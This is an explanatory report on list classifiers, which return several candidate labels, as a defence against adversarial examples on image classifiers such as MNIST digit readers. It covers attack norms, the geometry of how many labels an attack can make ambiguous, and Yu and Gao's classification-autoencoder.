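# Classifiers that return a list of labels as a defence against adversarial examples

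## What a list classifier is and what counts as success

A list classifier is an image classifier that returns several candidate labels for each input instead of one. For a badly written digit, an ordinary classifier returns "7", while a list classifier may return "7 or 9". Researchers have proposed list classifiers as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them but a person still sees the original class. An attacker may well get a wrong label to the top of the list, but the defence still succeeds if the right label is on the list, where a person or a second program can use it.

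### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It uses a photograph of a panda and a copy with a faint pattern added, which look the same to people. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. The pattern was too faint for an 8-bit PNG file to store, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018).

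The pattern looks like noise but is far from random. For every pixel, Goodfellow and his co-authors worked out whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the network's error on the correct label, and then moved all the pixels by the same small step in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the cost that training tries to minimise, ε the size of the step and η the resulting change. For the panda, ε was 0.007. Steps this small do damage because their effects add up across many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst-case change shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Others have offered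 different explanations, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues treat the question as open in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

The general condition for a successful attack is short. In the notation of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for an image x whose correct label is c\*. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

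argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c\*  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to an image that makes a wrong label score highest while staying within a perturbation radius ε. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. Nobody can search every possible δ, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower the figure.

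The radius depends on how one measures the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual norms. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels change. For example, MNIST is a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Shifting all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L0 distance of 784. Switching ten pixels from black to white gives an L∞ distance of 1, an L2 distance of about 3.2 and an L0 distance of 10. The two changes are nearly the same size by L2, even though the first slightly alters every pixel and the second completely alters only ten.

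No norm matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, and the same radius can mean different things for different images. For small colour photographs, the customary L∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST because its pixels are close to pure "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits easily. A robustness figure therefore means very little without the norm, radius and set of images used.

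What the attacker knows also matters. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the answers. The panda attack was white-box, since the formula above needs the network's parameters. Black-box attackers can instead estimate the same gradient from the confidence scores the system returns. They can also train a substitute network and use the images that fool it against the real target, which often works because different networks tend to fail on the same altered images. White-box attacks are less realistic but test a defence better, because they come closer to the worst case. A white-box attacker must also know any parts the defence adds, such as a list classifier's rule for deciding which labels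 go on the list.

### Rebuilding an image under a label

That rule needs a score for each label, which can come from an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an image into a short string of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. For MNIST, the input and output each have 784 numbers, and the code has far fewer. Training adjusts both halves until the output resembles the input. The code is too short to hold every pixel separately, so the network must rely on regularities in the training images. A decoder trained on digits therefore produces digit-like images whatever code it receives.

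An ordinary autoencoder does not use class labels, whereas class-conditional reconstruction requires the network to rebuild the input as a member of one named class. Yu and Gao (2021), in *A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries*, do this by reserving a separate part of the code for each label and blanking the rest before decoding. An image of a 7 should come back nearly unchanged when rebuilt under the label 7, but visibly different under the label 0. The reconstruction error for a label is the distance between the input and the image rebuilt under that label, so ten labels give ten errors. A low error is evidence for a label but not proof, because a flexible decoder may also make a passable copy of a sloppy 7 under the label 9. If 9 is then included in the list, it is a false inclusion.

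### How the attacker's task changes

Write s_l(x) for the score of label l on image x, whether that score comes from reconstruction or from anything else. A list classifier with inclusion threshold D returns

Γ(x) = { l : s_l(x) > D }.

A list classifier assumes that each input has one correct label, and returns several because it cannot identify the correct one. This differs from multi-label classification, the setting of *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024), where one picture may contain a dog, a car and a tree, and all three labels are correct.

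An attacker beats a single-label classifier by making one wrong label score higher than the right one. To beat a list classifier, the attacker must remove the right label from the list by lowering its score until s_{c\*}(x + δ) ≤ D. For example, suppose the threshold D is 10% and an attack on a picture of a panda leaves "gibbon" at 60% and "panda" at 30%. The single-label classifier wrongly returns "gibbon", but the list classifier returns "gibbon, panda", which still includes the right label. To beat the list classifier, the attacker must lower "panda" to 10% or below while keeping the perturbation within the same radius.

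Whether that is much harder depends on the scores. GoogLeNet's confidences add up to 100%, so when "gibbon" reached 99.3%, at most 0.7% remained for "panda" and all other classes combined. A list of every label with at least 10% confidence would have contained only "gibbon". Listing every label above a threshold therefore does not defend an ordinary network against an attack that strong. The right label needs a score that does not fall sharply when a wrong label's score rises, and reconstruction might provide one.

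Another kind of list returns the k highest-scoring labels, whatever their scores. To remove the right label from this list, the attacker must make k wrong labels score higher than the right one with a single perturbation. There is some reason to think this is harder than raising just one wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked, while discussing a different training method, that one change usually cannot align with the weights of all classes at once. But k may be much smaller than the number of classes. The remark also applies only loosely to the threshold list, where the attacker has just one score to lower.

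When a classifier returns a list, an attacker can also try to fill it with wrong labels instead of removing the right one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes an attack that searches for the perturbation that makes the label set as large, and so as uninformative, as possible. The right label may remain in the set after such an attack.

### List coverage and list size

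Two quantities therefore describe a list classifier. List coverage is the share of inputs whose list contains the correct label. List size is the number of labels returned, usually as an average over inputs. For N test images x_i with correct labels y_i,

coverage = (1/N) · #{ i : y_i ∈ Γ(x_i) }  and  size = (1/N) · Σ |Γ(x_i)|.

Robust list coverage is the share of inputs whose list keeps the correct label under the strongest attack that the radius allows. It is the list equivalent of robust accuracy, and testing with particular attacks can likewise only overestimate it. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calls the corresponding measure for label sets "coverage under attack" and defines it for a given method of constructing the altered image.

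Coverage alone doesn't show that a list classifier is useful, because a program that ignores the image and returns every label has 100% coverage. On MNIST, it would return all ten digits for every image. Its robust coverage is also 100% against any attacker, at any radius and in any norm, but its output gives no information about the image. A program that picks three of the ten digits at random covers the right one 30% of the time, so the coverage of a three-label list should be compared with 30%, not zero.

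Adding labels to a list can never lower its coverage. If the list always includes the top-scoring label, its coverage is at least as high as the accuracy of that label alone, with or without an attack. Because this follows from the definition, the more interesting result is how many extra labels a gain in coverage required. Conformal prediction sets are label sets whose threshold is chosen on held-out data so that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate. Research on them uses the same two criteria, coverage and list size, under the names validity and efficiency. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes robust methods as addressing both.

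Even the average list size can mislead. If nine lists in ten hold one label and the tenth holds all ten digits, the average is 1.9, about the same as if nearly every list held two, but a user would find the two systems very different. An attacker can also inflate the list, so its size on clean images doesn't predict its size under attack. Both numbers need to be measured on attacked images too.

### Rejection as the alternative

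A classifier can also give no answer. Yu and Gao's basic network returns the label −1, for "problem image", when the input and its reconstruction differ too much. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that sends inputs to security analysts when its model marks them as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these inputs.

Rejection makes sense for an outlier, an input that belongs to none of the classes, such as a photograph sent to a digit reader, because there is no right label to list. But a 7 altered by an attacker is still a 7, and a refusal discards information that the list "7 or 9" would mostly keep. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working may also be satisfied with a refusal. Rejection also depends on recognising that something is wrong, and NIST warns that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as defending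 against them. An error rate needs to be reported with the rejection rate, because a classifier that rejects everything never gives a wrong label, just as a list of every label never omits the right one.

### Where the idea comes from

Yu and Gao, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that adversarial examples are "seemingly inevitable" for current deep networks, and that if a single answer cannot be made safe, a classifier might give several. They called this "uncertain but lossless" classification. The idea also came from looking at attacked digits that their encoder had mislabelled. The decoder could still produce a close copy of the attacked image when it worked from the correct label, so the right answer was still in the network and only the choice among answers had gone wrong.

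The proposal requires only that adversarial attacks remain a problem, not that they be "inevitable". They do remain one, and Salvatore and colleagues still called them a "persistent failure mode" in 2026, more than a decade after their discovery. "Lossless" refers only to coverage and does not limit the length of the list.

This report first explains why the right label should survive an attack and how long a list must be to include it. It then describes how to build a list classifier, starting with Yu and Gao's classification-autoencoder and continuing with other ways of checking a label by reconstruction. Choosing the list size and attacking the list come next because both depend on the design. The report then compares list classifiers with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples, and with certified methods, which prove that no change within the radius can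 alter some property of the output. It uses those comparisons to judge what the evidence supports.

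## Why the right label can survive, and how long the list must be

An attacker can move an image by at most a known radius ε, so the original lies within ε of the attacked image x′ that a list classifier receives. If there are both 7s and 9s within that distance, nothing in x′ shows which of them the attacker started from, and the only safe answer is to list both.

### The shortest list that is always right

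Call an image natural if it is an unaltered image of the kind the classifier is meant to read. The reachable labels for an attacked image x′ are

R(x′) = { c : some natural image x of class c has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε }.

Let R(x′) be the set of labels that have a natural image within ε of the input x′. A classifier that stays right under every attack must list every label in R(x′). If it left out a label c, an attacker could start from a natural image of class c near x′ and turn it into x′, and the list would not contain the right label. Listing exactly R(x′) is also enough, because the original image is within ε of x′, so its label is in R(x′).

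The smallest list size that guarantees the right label is included is the largest number of classes that an attacker can reach from one point. No network design or training method can get below this size without sometimes being wrong. Building the ideal classifier would require knowing every natural image, so nobody can do it, but its list size is a limit against which to judge real classifiers.

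### What extra labels gain in L2

Let s be the smallest L2 distance between natural images of different classes. If ε is below s/2, one label is enough, because any two natural images within ε of x′ are less than s apart and so must share a class. At ε = s/2, the attacker can move either image of the closest pair to their midpoint, so one label no longer suffices.

Suppose there are three classes, with one image of each at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side s. The midpoint of a side is 0.5s from two corners but 0.866s from the third. The centre g is s/√3, or about 0.577s, from all three. Every other point is further than that from at least one corner, because the squared distances from any point p to the corners add up to s² + 3‖p − g‖², so at least one of them is more than s²/3 unless p is g. If ε is between 0.5s and 0.577s, an attacker can therefore leave two labels in doubt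 but never three, and a list of two labels is long enough to always include the right one.

The argument works for any number of classes. If L + 1 images are all at least s apart, their squared distances from any point add up to at least Ls²/2. One of them must then be at least s√(L/(2(L + 1))) away. A list of L labels therefore suffices whenever

ε < s · √(L / (2(L + 1))).

| Labels on the list | Largest safe radius | Gain over one label |
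|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500s | none |
| 2 | 0.577s | 15% |
| 3 | 0.612s | 22% |
| 9 | 0.671s | 34% |
| No limit | 0.707s | 41% |

The second label brings the largest gain, and each later label adds less. These figures come from elementary geometry, not from published results about neural networks, and hold for any arrangement of images with separation s. A particular data set may allow short lists at larger radii, for example if only two of its classes come close to each other.

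Jung's theorem, a classical result in geometry, covers the opposite case, where the points are close together. Any L + 1 points no more than t apart fit in a ball of radius t√(L/(2(L + 1))). If L + 1 images, each of a different class, are that close, an attacker who can move an image by that radius can move any of them to the centre of the ball, where a list of L labels must omit at least one of their classes.

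Real triples of images rarely form equilateral triangles. If a 9 lies roughly between a 4 and a 7, the smallest ball around the 4 and the 7 may also contain the 9, so the attacker needs no larger a change to reach all three labels than to reach the outer two. Mathematicians therefore distinguish the smallest ball containing a set of points from a ball with every point on its surface. *Multiple Packing* (2022), a paper on infinite arrangements of points, makes this distinction.

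### Why L∞ gives no such gain

If images of different classes are at the corners of a cube with side s, any two differ by s in at least one pixel and by no more than s in any pixel, so their L∞ distance is s. The centre differs from every corner by s/2 in each pixel. With four pixels, the cube has sixteen corners, enough for all ten digits. One label is enough if an attacker can change each pixel by less than s/2, but at s/2 the attacker can move any of the ten images to the centre, so the list may need all ten labels.

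The cube is an extreme example of a rule that always holds in L∞: if an attacker can confuse each pair of images in a set, the attacker can also confuse the whole set at once. The images within ε of a given image form a box, with an interval of allowed brightness for each pixel. If every two of several boxes overlap, then every two of their intervals overlap at each pixel, so all the intervals there share a value. These shared values make up an image that lies in all the boxes. The equilateral triangle shows that the rule is false in L2, and this difference is the source of the L2 gain.

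Using L0 distance gives no general gain either. Suppose each class has one image, with a single white pixel in a different place from the others. Any two of these images differ in two pixels, but a blank image differs from each in only one.

A short list may be enough against an L∞ attacker if few pairs of classes are close. For example, if some 4s and some 7s are near some 9s, but no 4 is near any 7, no attacked image needs all three labels. This depends on the data, and the separation s alone does not guarantee it.

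### List decoding

The same problem arises in communication, where a sender transmits one of an agreed set of signals, called codewords, and the receiver must work out which one it was after noise has distorted it. In the 1950s Peter Elias and John Wozencraft introduced list decoding, in which the receiver returns a short list of candidates. *Multiple Packing* (2022) describes the Euclidean version, which places a ball around each codeword and requires that no point lie in more than a fixed number of balls. If the noise keeps the signal within its codeword's ball, a receiver that returns that many of the nearest codewords will always include the right one. For images, the attack corresponds to the noise, and the list contains the nearest classes.

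The L2 gain appears in this field too. Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues (2018), in *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels*, studied a jammer who may add any disturbance up to a power limit N to a signal with power limit P. A jammer who sees the signal exactly can push it halfway towards another codeword chosen at random, so that the receiver cannot tell which of the two was sent. If the receiver must give a single answer, this attack prevents reliable communication once N reaches P/2. A receiver that may return a list can still achieve a rate of ½ log(P/N), which stays positive until N reaches P. Power is proportional to squared distance, so doubling the tolerable power multiplies the tolerable distance by √2, the same factor as from 0.500s to 0.707s. But the lists in this result may grow with the length of the signal, while a digit reader has only ten labels.

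The comparison is limited because a communications engineer can choose codewords that are far apart, but the designer of a classifier can't choose how similar images of 4s and 9s are.

### How many classes real images bring within reach

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) measures these overlaps on real data to find how accurate the best possible single-label classifier could be under attack. It builds a "conflict hypergraph", which records every set of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same image. To always include the right label for that shared image, a list would need as many labels as there are images in the set.

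Dai and colleagues show why sets of three matter with an example of three equally common images of different classes. If an attacker can confuse each pair but not all three at once, the best single-label classifier chooses at random between the two possible labels and is right half the time. If the attacker can confuse all three, it is right only a third of the time. With lists of two, the best classifier is always right in the first case and right two thirds of the time in the second. For single labels, Dai and colleagues limit the sum of the probabilities of a correct answer over each conflicting set to 1. The same reasoning gives a limit of L for lists of L labels, so conflicts among L or fewer classes cause no errors. Dai and colleagues do not make this extension, and the lists in their paper are hints that the classifier receives, not answers that it returns.

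Whether several images conflict in L2 depends on the radius of the smallest ball around them, which can be computed from their pairwise distances alone. If D is the matrix of squared distances, the sphere through the images has squared radius 1/(2·1ᵀD⁻¹1), where 1 is a column of ones. For equally spaced images this reduces to the formula derived above.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found about 3 million conflicting sets of three images and 10 million sets of four at an L2 radius of 3. A classifier that is always right at that radius must therefore list at least four labels for some attacked images. The number needed may be higher, but searching for larger sets becomes very slow. At radius 4, the search took about three minutes for pairs and nearly three hours for sets of up to three, and did not finish within a day for sets of up to four.

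The worst case is a poor guide to the typical case, though. Adding those millions of larger sets to the calculation at radius 3 did not change the bound on the best single-label classifier's accuracy. Conflicts are also concentrated in a few pairs of classes. On MNIST at radius 3, the pairs 4/9 and 7/9 were much harder to separate than any others, so a short list such as "4 or 9" would cover much of the unavoidable ambiguity.

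The distances between MNIST digits explain why. On average, the nearest image of another class is 4.33 away from a 1 and 7.07 away from a 0, with the other digits in between. Conflicts should become common at half these distances, roughly 2.2 to 3.5. When Dai and colleagues restricted MNIST to the digits 1, 4 and 7, the smallest possible error rate was 0.45% at radius 2, 2.6% at 2.5, 11% at 3 and 26% at 3.5. The average distances cannot replace s in the formula, because s depends on the closest pair in the whole data set.

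Real networks fail at much smaller radii than this. On three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues could not get an adversarially trained network's error much below 60% on its training images, at a radius where the optimal error was near zero. Random guessing among three classes gives 67% error. At such radii, an ideal classifier would need only one label for almost every image. The main reason to return several labels is therefore that networks are imperfect, not that the images are ambiguous.

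These optimal figures come from finite samples. At radius 3, the smallest possible error on the three digits rose from 8.8% with 1,000 training images per class to 11% with all of them, because a denser sample contains more close pairs. The full population of digits is denser still, so the smallest possible error on it is probably higher.

Learning theory could in principle show how many training images a robust list classifier needs, but its main results concern problems with only two labels, where a list of two rules nothing out. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) studies which families of classifiers an algorithm can learn robustly in this two-label setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when each faces its worst-case data distribution.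 Their method trains many robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their votes. The theorem does not establish the same result for lists, though such a result would be encouraging.

### A guarantee from reconstruction distance

The ideal classifier needs the distance from x′ to the nearest natural image of each class. A generator, a network that produces images of a given class from a code, can stand in for the unknown set of natural images. Let G_c(z) be the image that the class-c generator makes from code z, and define

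d_c(x) = min over z of ‖x − G_c(z)‖₂.

This distance is the smallest possible reconstruction error for class c. A low distance corresponds to a high score, so the classifier lists the labels whose distance is at most some threshold.

An attack can change this distance only slowly. Suppose g is the class-c image nearest to x. After a perturbation δ of length at most ε, g is at most d_c(x) + ε from the attacked image, by the triangle inequality. Running the argument backwards gives the opposite bound, so

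|d_c(x + δ) − d_c(x)| ≤ ε.

Suppose the right class has a distance of at most a on the clean image. Under attack its distance is at most a + ε, so a threshold of a + ε keeps the right label on the list. A wrong class gets onto the list only if its attacked distance is also at most a + ε, which requires a clean distance of at most a + 2ε. For example, if a = 2 and ε = 1, the threshold is 3, and a wrong label whose clean distance exceeds 4 can never get onto the list. The number of classes within a + 2ε of a clean image is therefore an upper limit on the length of its list under any allowed attack. If the generators could make exactly the natural images, a would be zero and the rule would return exactly the reachable labels.

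Unlike confidence scores, distances to different classes do not have to move in opposite directions. An attacker may bring an image of a 7 closer to the 9s, but the altered image is still within ε of the original. This is the best theoretical reason to expect the right label to survive. It follows directly from the triangle inequality and depends on two conditions.

The first condition is an exact search. The formula uses the nearest image the generator can make, but finding it requires a search over all codes, and an ordinary search can stop at a poor match. The measured distance is then too large, which can remove the right label from the list. An attacker may look for images on which the search for the right class fails. The condition matters both for analysis by synthesis, which searches for a code at test time, and for autoencoders such as Yu and Gao's network, in which an encoder estimates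 the code in one step. A small change to the image may sharply change that estimate, so the bound on d_c does not carry over to the reconstruction error the network computes.

The second condition is that the generator reconstructs clean images well. If the right class has a distance of at most a for only 95% of them, the guarantee covers only those 95%. Raising the bound a covers more images but lets more wrong labels onto the list. A more flexible generator can lower the distance for the right class, but it may lower the distances for wrong classes too.

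The norm matters as well. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.25, the radius Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, can move an image by an L2 distance of 7 by changing all 784 pixels. That is at least as large as the average distance from most digits to the nearest digit of another class. Raising the threshold by 7 would put nearly every label on the list. The guarantee holds for L∞ if one measures reconstruction error in L∞, but then the generator must match every pixel closely, since a single badly rebuilt pixel determines the distance.

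### Lists compared with detection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, detecting attacked images is easier than classifying them by at most a factor of two in the radius of the attack. Suppose a detector labels clean images correctly and, for any change up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. It can be turned into a single-label classifier that is robust up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the attacked image, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the image for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

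The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be right. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 yields a detector robust to ε. Both constructions involve searches that are impractical for deep networks.

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the results claimed for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75%, with rejection, at an L2 radius of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Another detector was claimed to work on MNIST at a radius of 8.9. In measurements by Dai and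 colleagues, the average distance to another class is less than that for every digit, so an attacker could replace many digits with real digits of another class. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that were not designed against them.

Tramèr compared the construction to minimum-distance decoding, in which a receiver picks the nearest codeword. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. List decoding falls between detection and correction, and the L2 formula can be used to estimate where. A perfect detector at radius ε must accept every natural image under its own label, so natural images of different classes must be more than ε apart. With s = ε, the formula gives an ideal classifier a guaranteed radius of 0.5ε with one label, 0.577ε with two and at most 0.707ε with longer lists. In L∞ the guaranteed radius stays at 0.5ε however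 long the list is, unless it contains every label.

Tramèr's theorem does not cover lists, and this extension proves that suitable lists exist but does not show how to compute them. It is still useful for checking experiments. Separation alone guarantees that a two-label list can tolerate an L2 radius only 15% larger than a single-label classifier can. If the list appears to tolerate twice the radius, the single-label classifier may have been far from ideal, the data may have been unusually favourable, or the attack on the list may have been too weak.

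### Where attacks leave the right label

Experiments have long shown that the right label often stays near the top of the network's ranking. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, developed a method that finds and blurs the smallest image region responsible for a network's answer. They used it on 5,000 attacked images to blur whatever supported the wrong label. The network's original label returned to first place 40.64% of the time and was always in the top five. But the attack was not designed to resist the blurring or to push the original label out of the top five. Without the same count for unblurred images, it is also unclear how much the blurring contributed.

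*On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) compares four attacks on networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Three are variants of the gradient-sign method behind the panda example. One pushes the image away from its original label, another towards a random label, and the third towards the label the network considered least likely. The fourth, DeepFool, repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest estimated class boundary and stops as soon as the label changes. For one network, ResNet-50, the results varied considerably with the attacker's aim.

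| Attack | Right label first | Right label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.25% | 84.98% |
| DeepFool | 42.54% | 82.59% |
| Gradient sign, away from original label | 16.72% | 64.06% |
| Gradient sign, towards random label | 0.10% | 9.30% |
| Gradient sign, towards least likely label | 0.01% | 0.70% |

A five-label list appears to work very well against DeepFool but not at all against the least-likely-label attack. DeepFool had little effect on the first label, which suggests that many of its attacks failed outright. Attacks like DeepFool make the smallest change that puts a wrong label first, so when they succeed, they tend to promote a label that was already near the top, and the original first label usually drops only a little. With DeepFool, the wrong label that ended up first had been second in the network's original ranking 66% of the time, and between second and fifth 92% of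 the time.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the original label from the wrong one, using a record of which wrong labels the same attack had produced from each original label. On MNIST this worked for 40% of images, against 11% for random guessing. After the least-likely-label attack on ResNet-50, the method's five best guesses included the right label 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the network's own top five. The method worked here because the least likely label is fairly predictable from the original. When the attacker chose the target label at random, five guesses did no better than chance.

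The original label was also harder to recover after more confident attacks. When Li and colleagues required the gradient-sign attack on another network, AlexNet, to give the wrong label at least 90% confidence, the share of images whose original label stayed in the top five guesses fell from 37% to 22%. Even the attack that almost always removed the right label from the top five was designed only to promote a wrong one. An attacker who knows that the defence returns a list can lower the right label's score directly.

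## Building the list with a classification-autoencoder

The rankings in those experiments came from ordinary classifiers. Yu and Gao's classification-autoencoder (CAE) can score labels by reconstruction instead. Their list classifier (LCAE) reconstructs a digit once for each of the ten labels, compares each reconstruction with the input, and lists the labels whose reconstructions match best.

### One block of code for each label

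A CAE has an encoder and a decoder like any autoencoder, but its code has a fixed layout. On MNIST the code is 100 numbers long and consists of ten blocks of ten, one block for each digit. Write h_l(x) for the block that belongs to label l when the encoder reads image x. The score for the label is the sum of the numbers in its block:

S_l(x) = h_{l,1}(x) + h_{l,2}(x) + … + h_{l,10}(x).

The label with the highest sum is the encoder's answer, so the encoder is already a complete classifier without the decoder.

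To rebuild the image under label l, the network keeps block l, sets the other ninety numbers to zero and passes the result to the decoder:

x̂_l = Dec(0, …, 0, h_l(x), 0, …, 0).

The position of the non-zero block determines which digit the decoder draws, and the ten numbers in the block describe how to draw it. The score fixes only the sum of these numbers, so many different patterns can have the same sum, and each can represent a different slant, thickness or shape of the same digit.

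This layout is one reason the right label might survive an attack. Suppose for an image of a 7, block 7 adds up to 12 and block 9 to 3. An attacker who wants the answer "9" can raise the sum of block 9 to 13 without changing block 7. The classification is now wrong, but the decoder still receives the same ten numbers for label 7 and draws the same 7. Yu and Gao saw this kind of result in the attacked digits that gave them the idea for the list.

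The layout also allows the opposite attack, in which an attacker rearranges the numbers in block 7 while keeping their sum at 12. The encoder still outputs "7", but the decoder draws a different image under that label, perhaps one that looks nothing like the input. A defence that relies on reconstruction therefore has to resist attacks that an ordinary accuracy test would not detect, because the classification is still right.

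### Training both halves together

Yu and Gao train the encoder and decoder on one loss with two terms. For an image x with correct label y, it is

J(θ, x, y) = −log( exp(S_y(x)) / Σ_l exp(S_l(x)) ) + ‖x − x̂_y‖²,

where θ stands for the parameters of both halves. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with the block sums as scores. It falls as the sum for the correct label rises above the others. The second term is the squared reconstruction error under the correct label.

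The second term covers only the correct label, so when the network trains on a 7, the loss doesn't penalise a good copy of that 7 under the label 9. Yu and Gao rely on an indirect effect to prevent this. The decoder is trained on block 9 only when the input is a 9, so it should draw something like a 9 from that block whatever the encoder puts there. This probably works well for pairs such as 0 and 7. It works less well for similar digits, because a decoder that can draw every style of 9 can also draw some that pass for a 7. A short block helps, since ten numbers allow fewer odd shapes than fifty would.

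Yu and Gao also give a version of the loss for adversarial training. It borrows the method of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which treats training as a contest between the network and an attacker:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y).

For each training image, an inner loop uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation δ within the allowed radius that makes the loss as large as possible. It takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss, moving the image back inside the radius whenever a step takes it outside. The outer loop then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

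Yu and Gao do not say which of the two losses produced their reported results. If the LCAE network had the same kind of training as the best MNIST network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, some of its coverage under attack may come from that training and not from the list. The network in that paper kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks tested, with a single label per image.

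### One label or none

The basic CAE returns a single label. The encoder picks the label with the highest block sum, the decoder reconstructs the image under that label, and the network compares the reconstruction error with two thresholds. If the reconstruction is close enough to the image, the network returns the label; otherwise it returns −1, which means "problem image".

This check makes the attacker's task harder, since a wrong label must now come with a convincing reconstruction. If an attack makes the network label a 7 as a 9, but the decoder draws a 9 that looks nothing like the input, the network rejects the image. But the single-label rule checks only the reconstruction for the predicted label, even though the decoder might have produced a near-perfect copy under the label 7.

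### From ten reconstructions to a list

The LCAE does look. It uses the same trained network and replaces only the final rule, which has six steps.

1. Encode the image once and decode it under each of the ten labels, which gives the reconstructions x̂_0 to x̂_9.
2. For each label l, compute the pixel error L_l between the input and x̂_l.
3. Turn both images into pure black and white and compute the distance D_l between these binarised versions. (D_l is not related to the inclusion threshold D.)
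4. Multiply the two to get a combined error, E_l = L_l · D_l.
5. From the smallest combined error, E_min, compute the probability that the image is an outlier.
6. Give each label a share proportional to 1/E_l, and list every label whose share is above the threshold D, which is 10%.

The list comes with the reconstructions, so a person who receives "7 or 9" can compare the reconstructed 7 and 9 with the input.

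These steps do not use the block sums, so an attacker who only raises the sum of block 9 above that of block 7 changes the encoder's prediction but not necessarily the list.

Binarising makes sense for MNIST because most pixels are already close to black or white. A reconstruction that is slightly grey all over has a noticeable pixel error, but its black-and-white version may match the input's exactly. A reconstruction with a missing stroke matches poorly with or without binarising. Binarising also removes most of the attacker's noise from the comparison, since a change of 0.25 to a pixel near 0 or 1 does not move it past the midpoint.

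That advantage may not extend to other images. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that the best adversarially trained network of the time did not do much better on MNIST than a network that simply binarised its input. They attributed this to MNIST's almost binary pixels. Colour photographs don't have almost binary pixels, so a binarised distance would discard much of what distinguishes their classes. The LCAE also binarises only for the comparison, so its encoder still receives the image with the attacker's noise in it.

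### The outlier probability

The formula in the fifth step is

P_outlier = (1 − exp(−(B·E_min)²)) / (1 + exp(−(B·E_min)²)), with B = 14.

If even the best reconstruction is poor, the image probably does not belong to any of the ten classes. The formula expresses this as a number between 0 and 1, and B sets the error at which the number starts to rise.

| Smallest combined error | Outlier probability |
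|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0004% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 24% |
| 0.075 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.15 | 98% |

The probability stays close to zero for any reasonable reconstruction, then rises quickly as the error grows. Setting B to 14 suits the size of the MNIST network's errors. A network with typical errors ten times larger would need a B ten times smaller to give the same probabilities.

Only this step depends on the absolute size of the errors. The shares in the sixth step depend only on the ratios between errors, so errors of 0.001 and 0.002 give two labels the same relative shares as errors of 0.1 and 0.2. Both reconstructions are poor in the second case, but only the outlier probability reflects this.

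### A list with one entry

Yu and Gao give the example of an image for which the label 1 has a combined error of about 0.0002, whose reciprocal is 5,000. Label 1 receives a share of 88.8%, so the ten reciprocals must add up to about 5,000 / 0.888, or 5,630. The other nine labels account for the remaining 630, an average of about 70 each. A reciprocal of 70 corresponds to an error of about 0.014, roughly seventy times the error for label 1.

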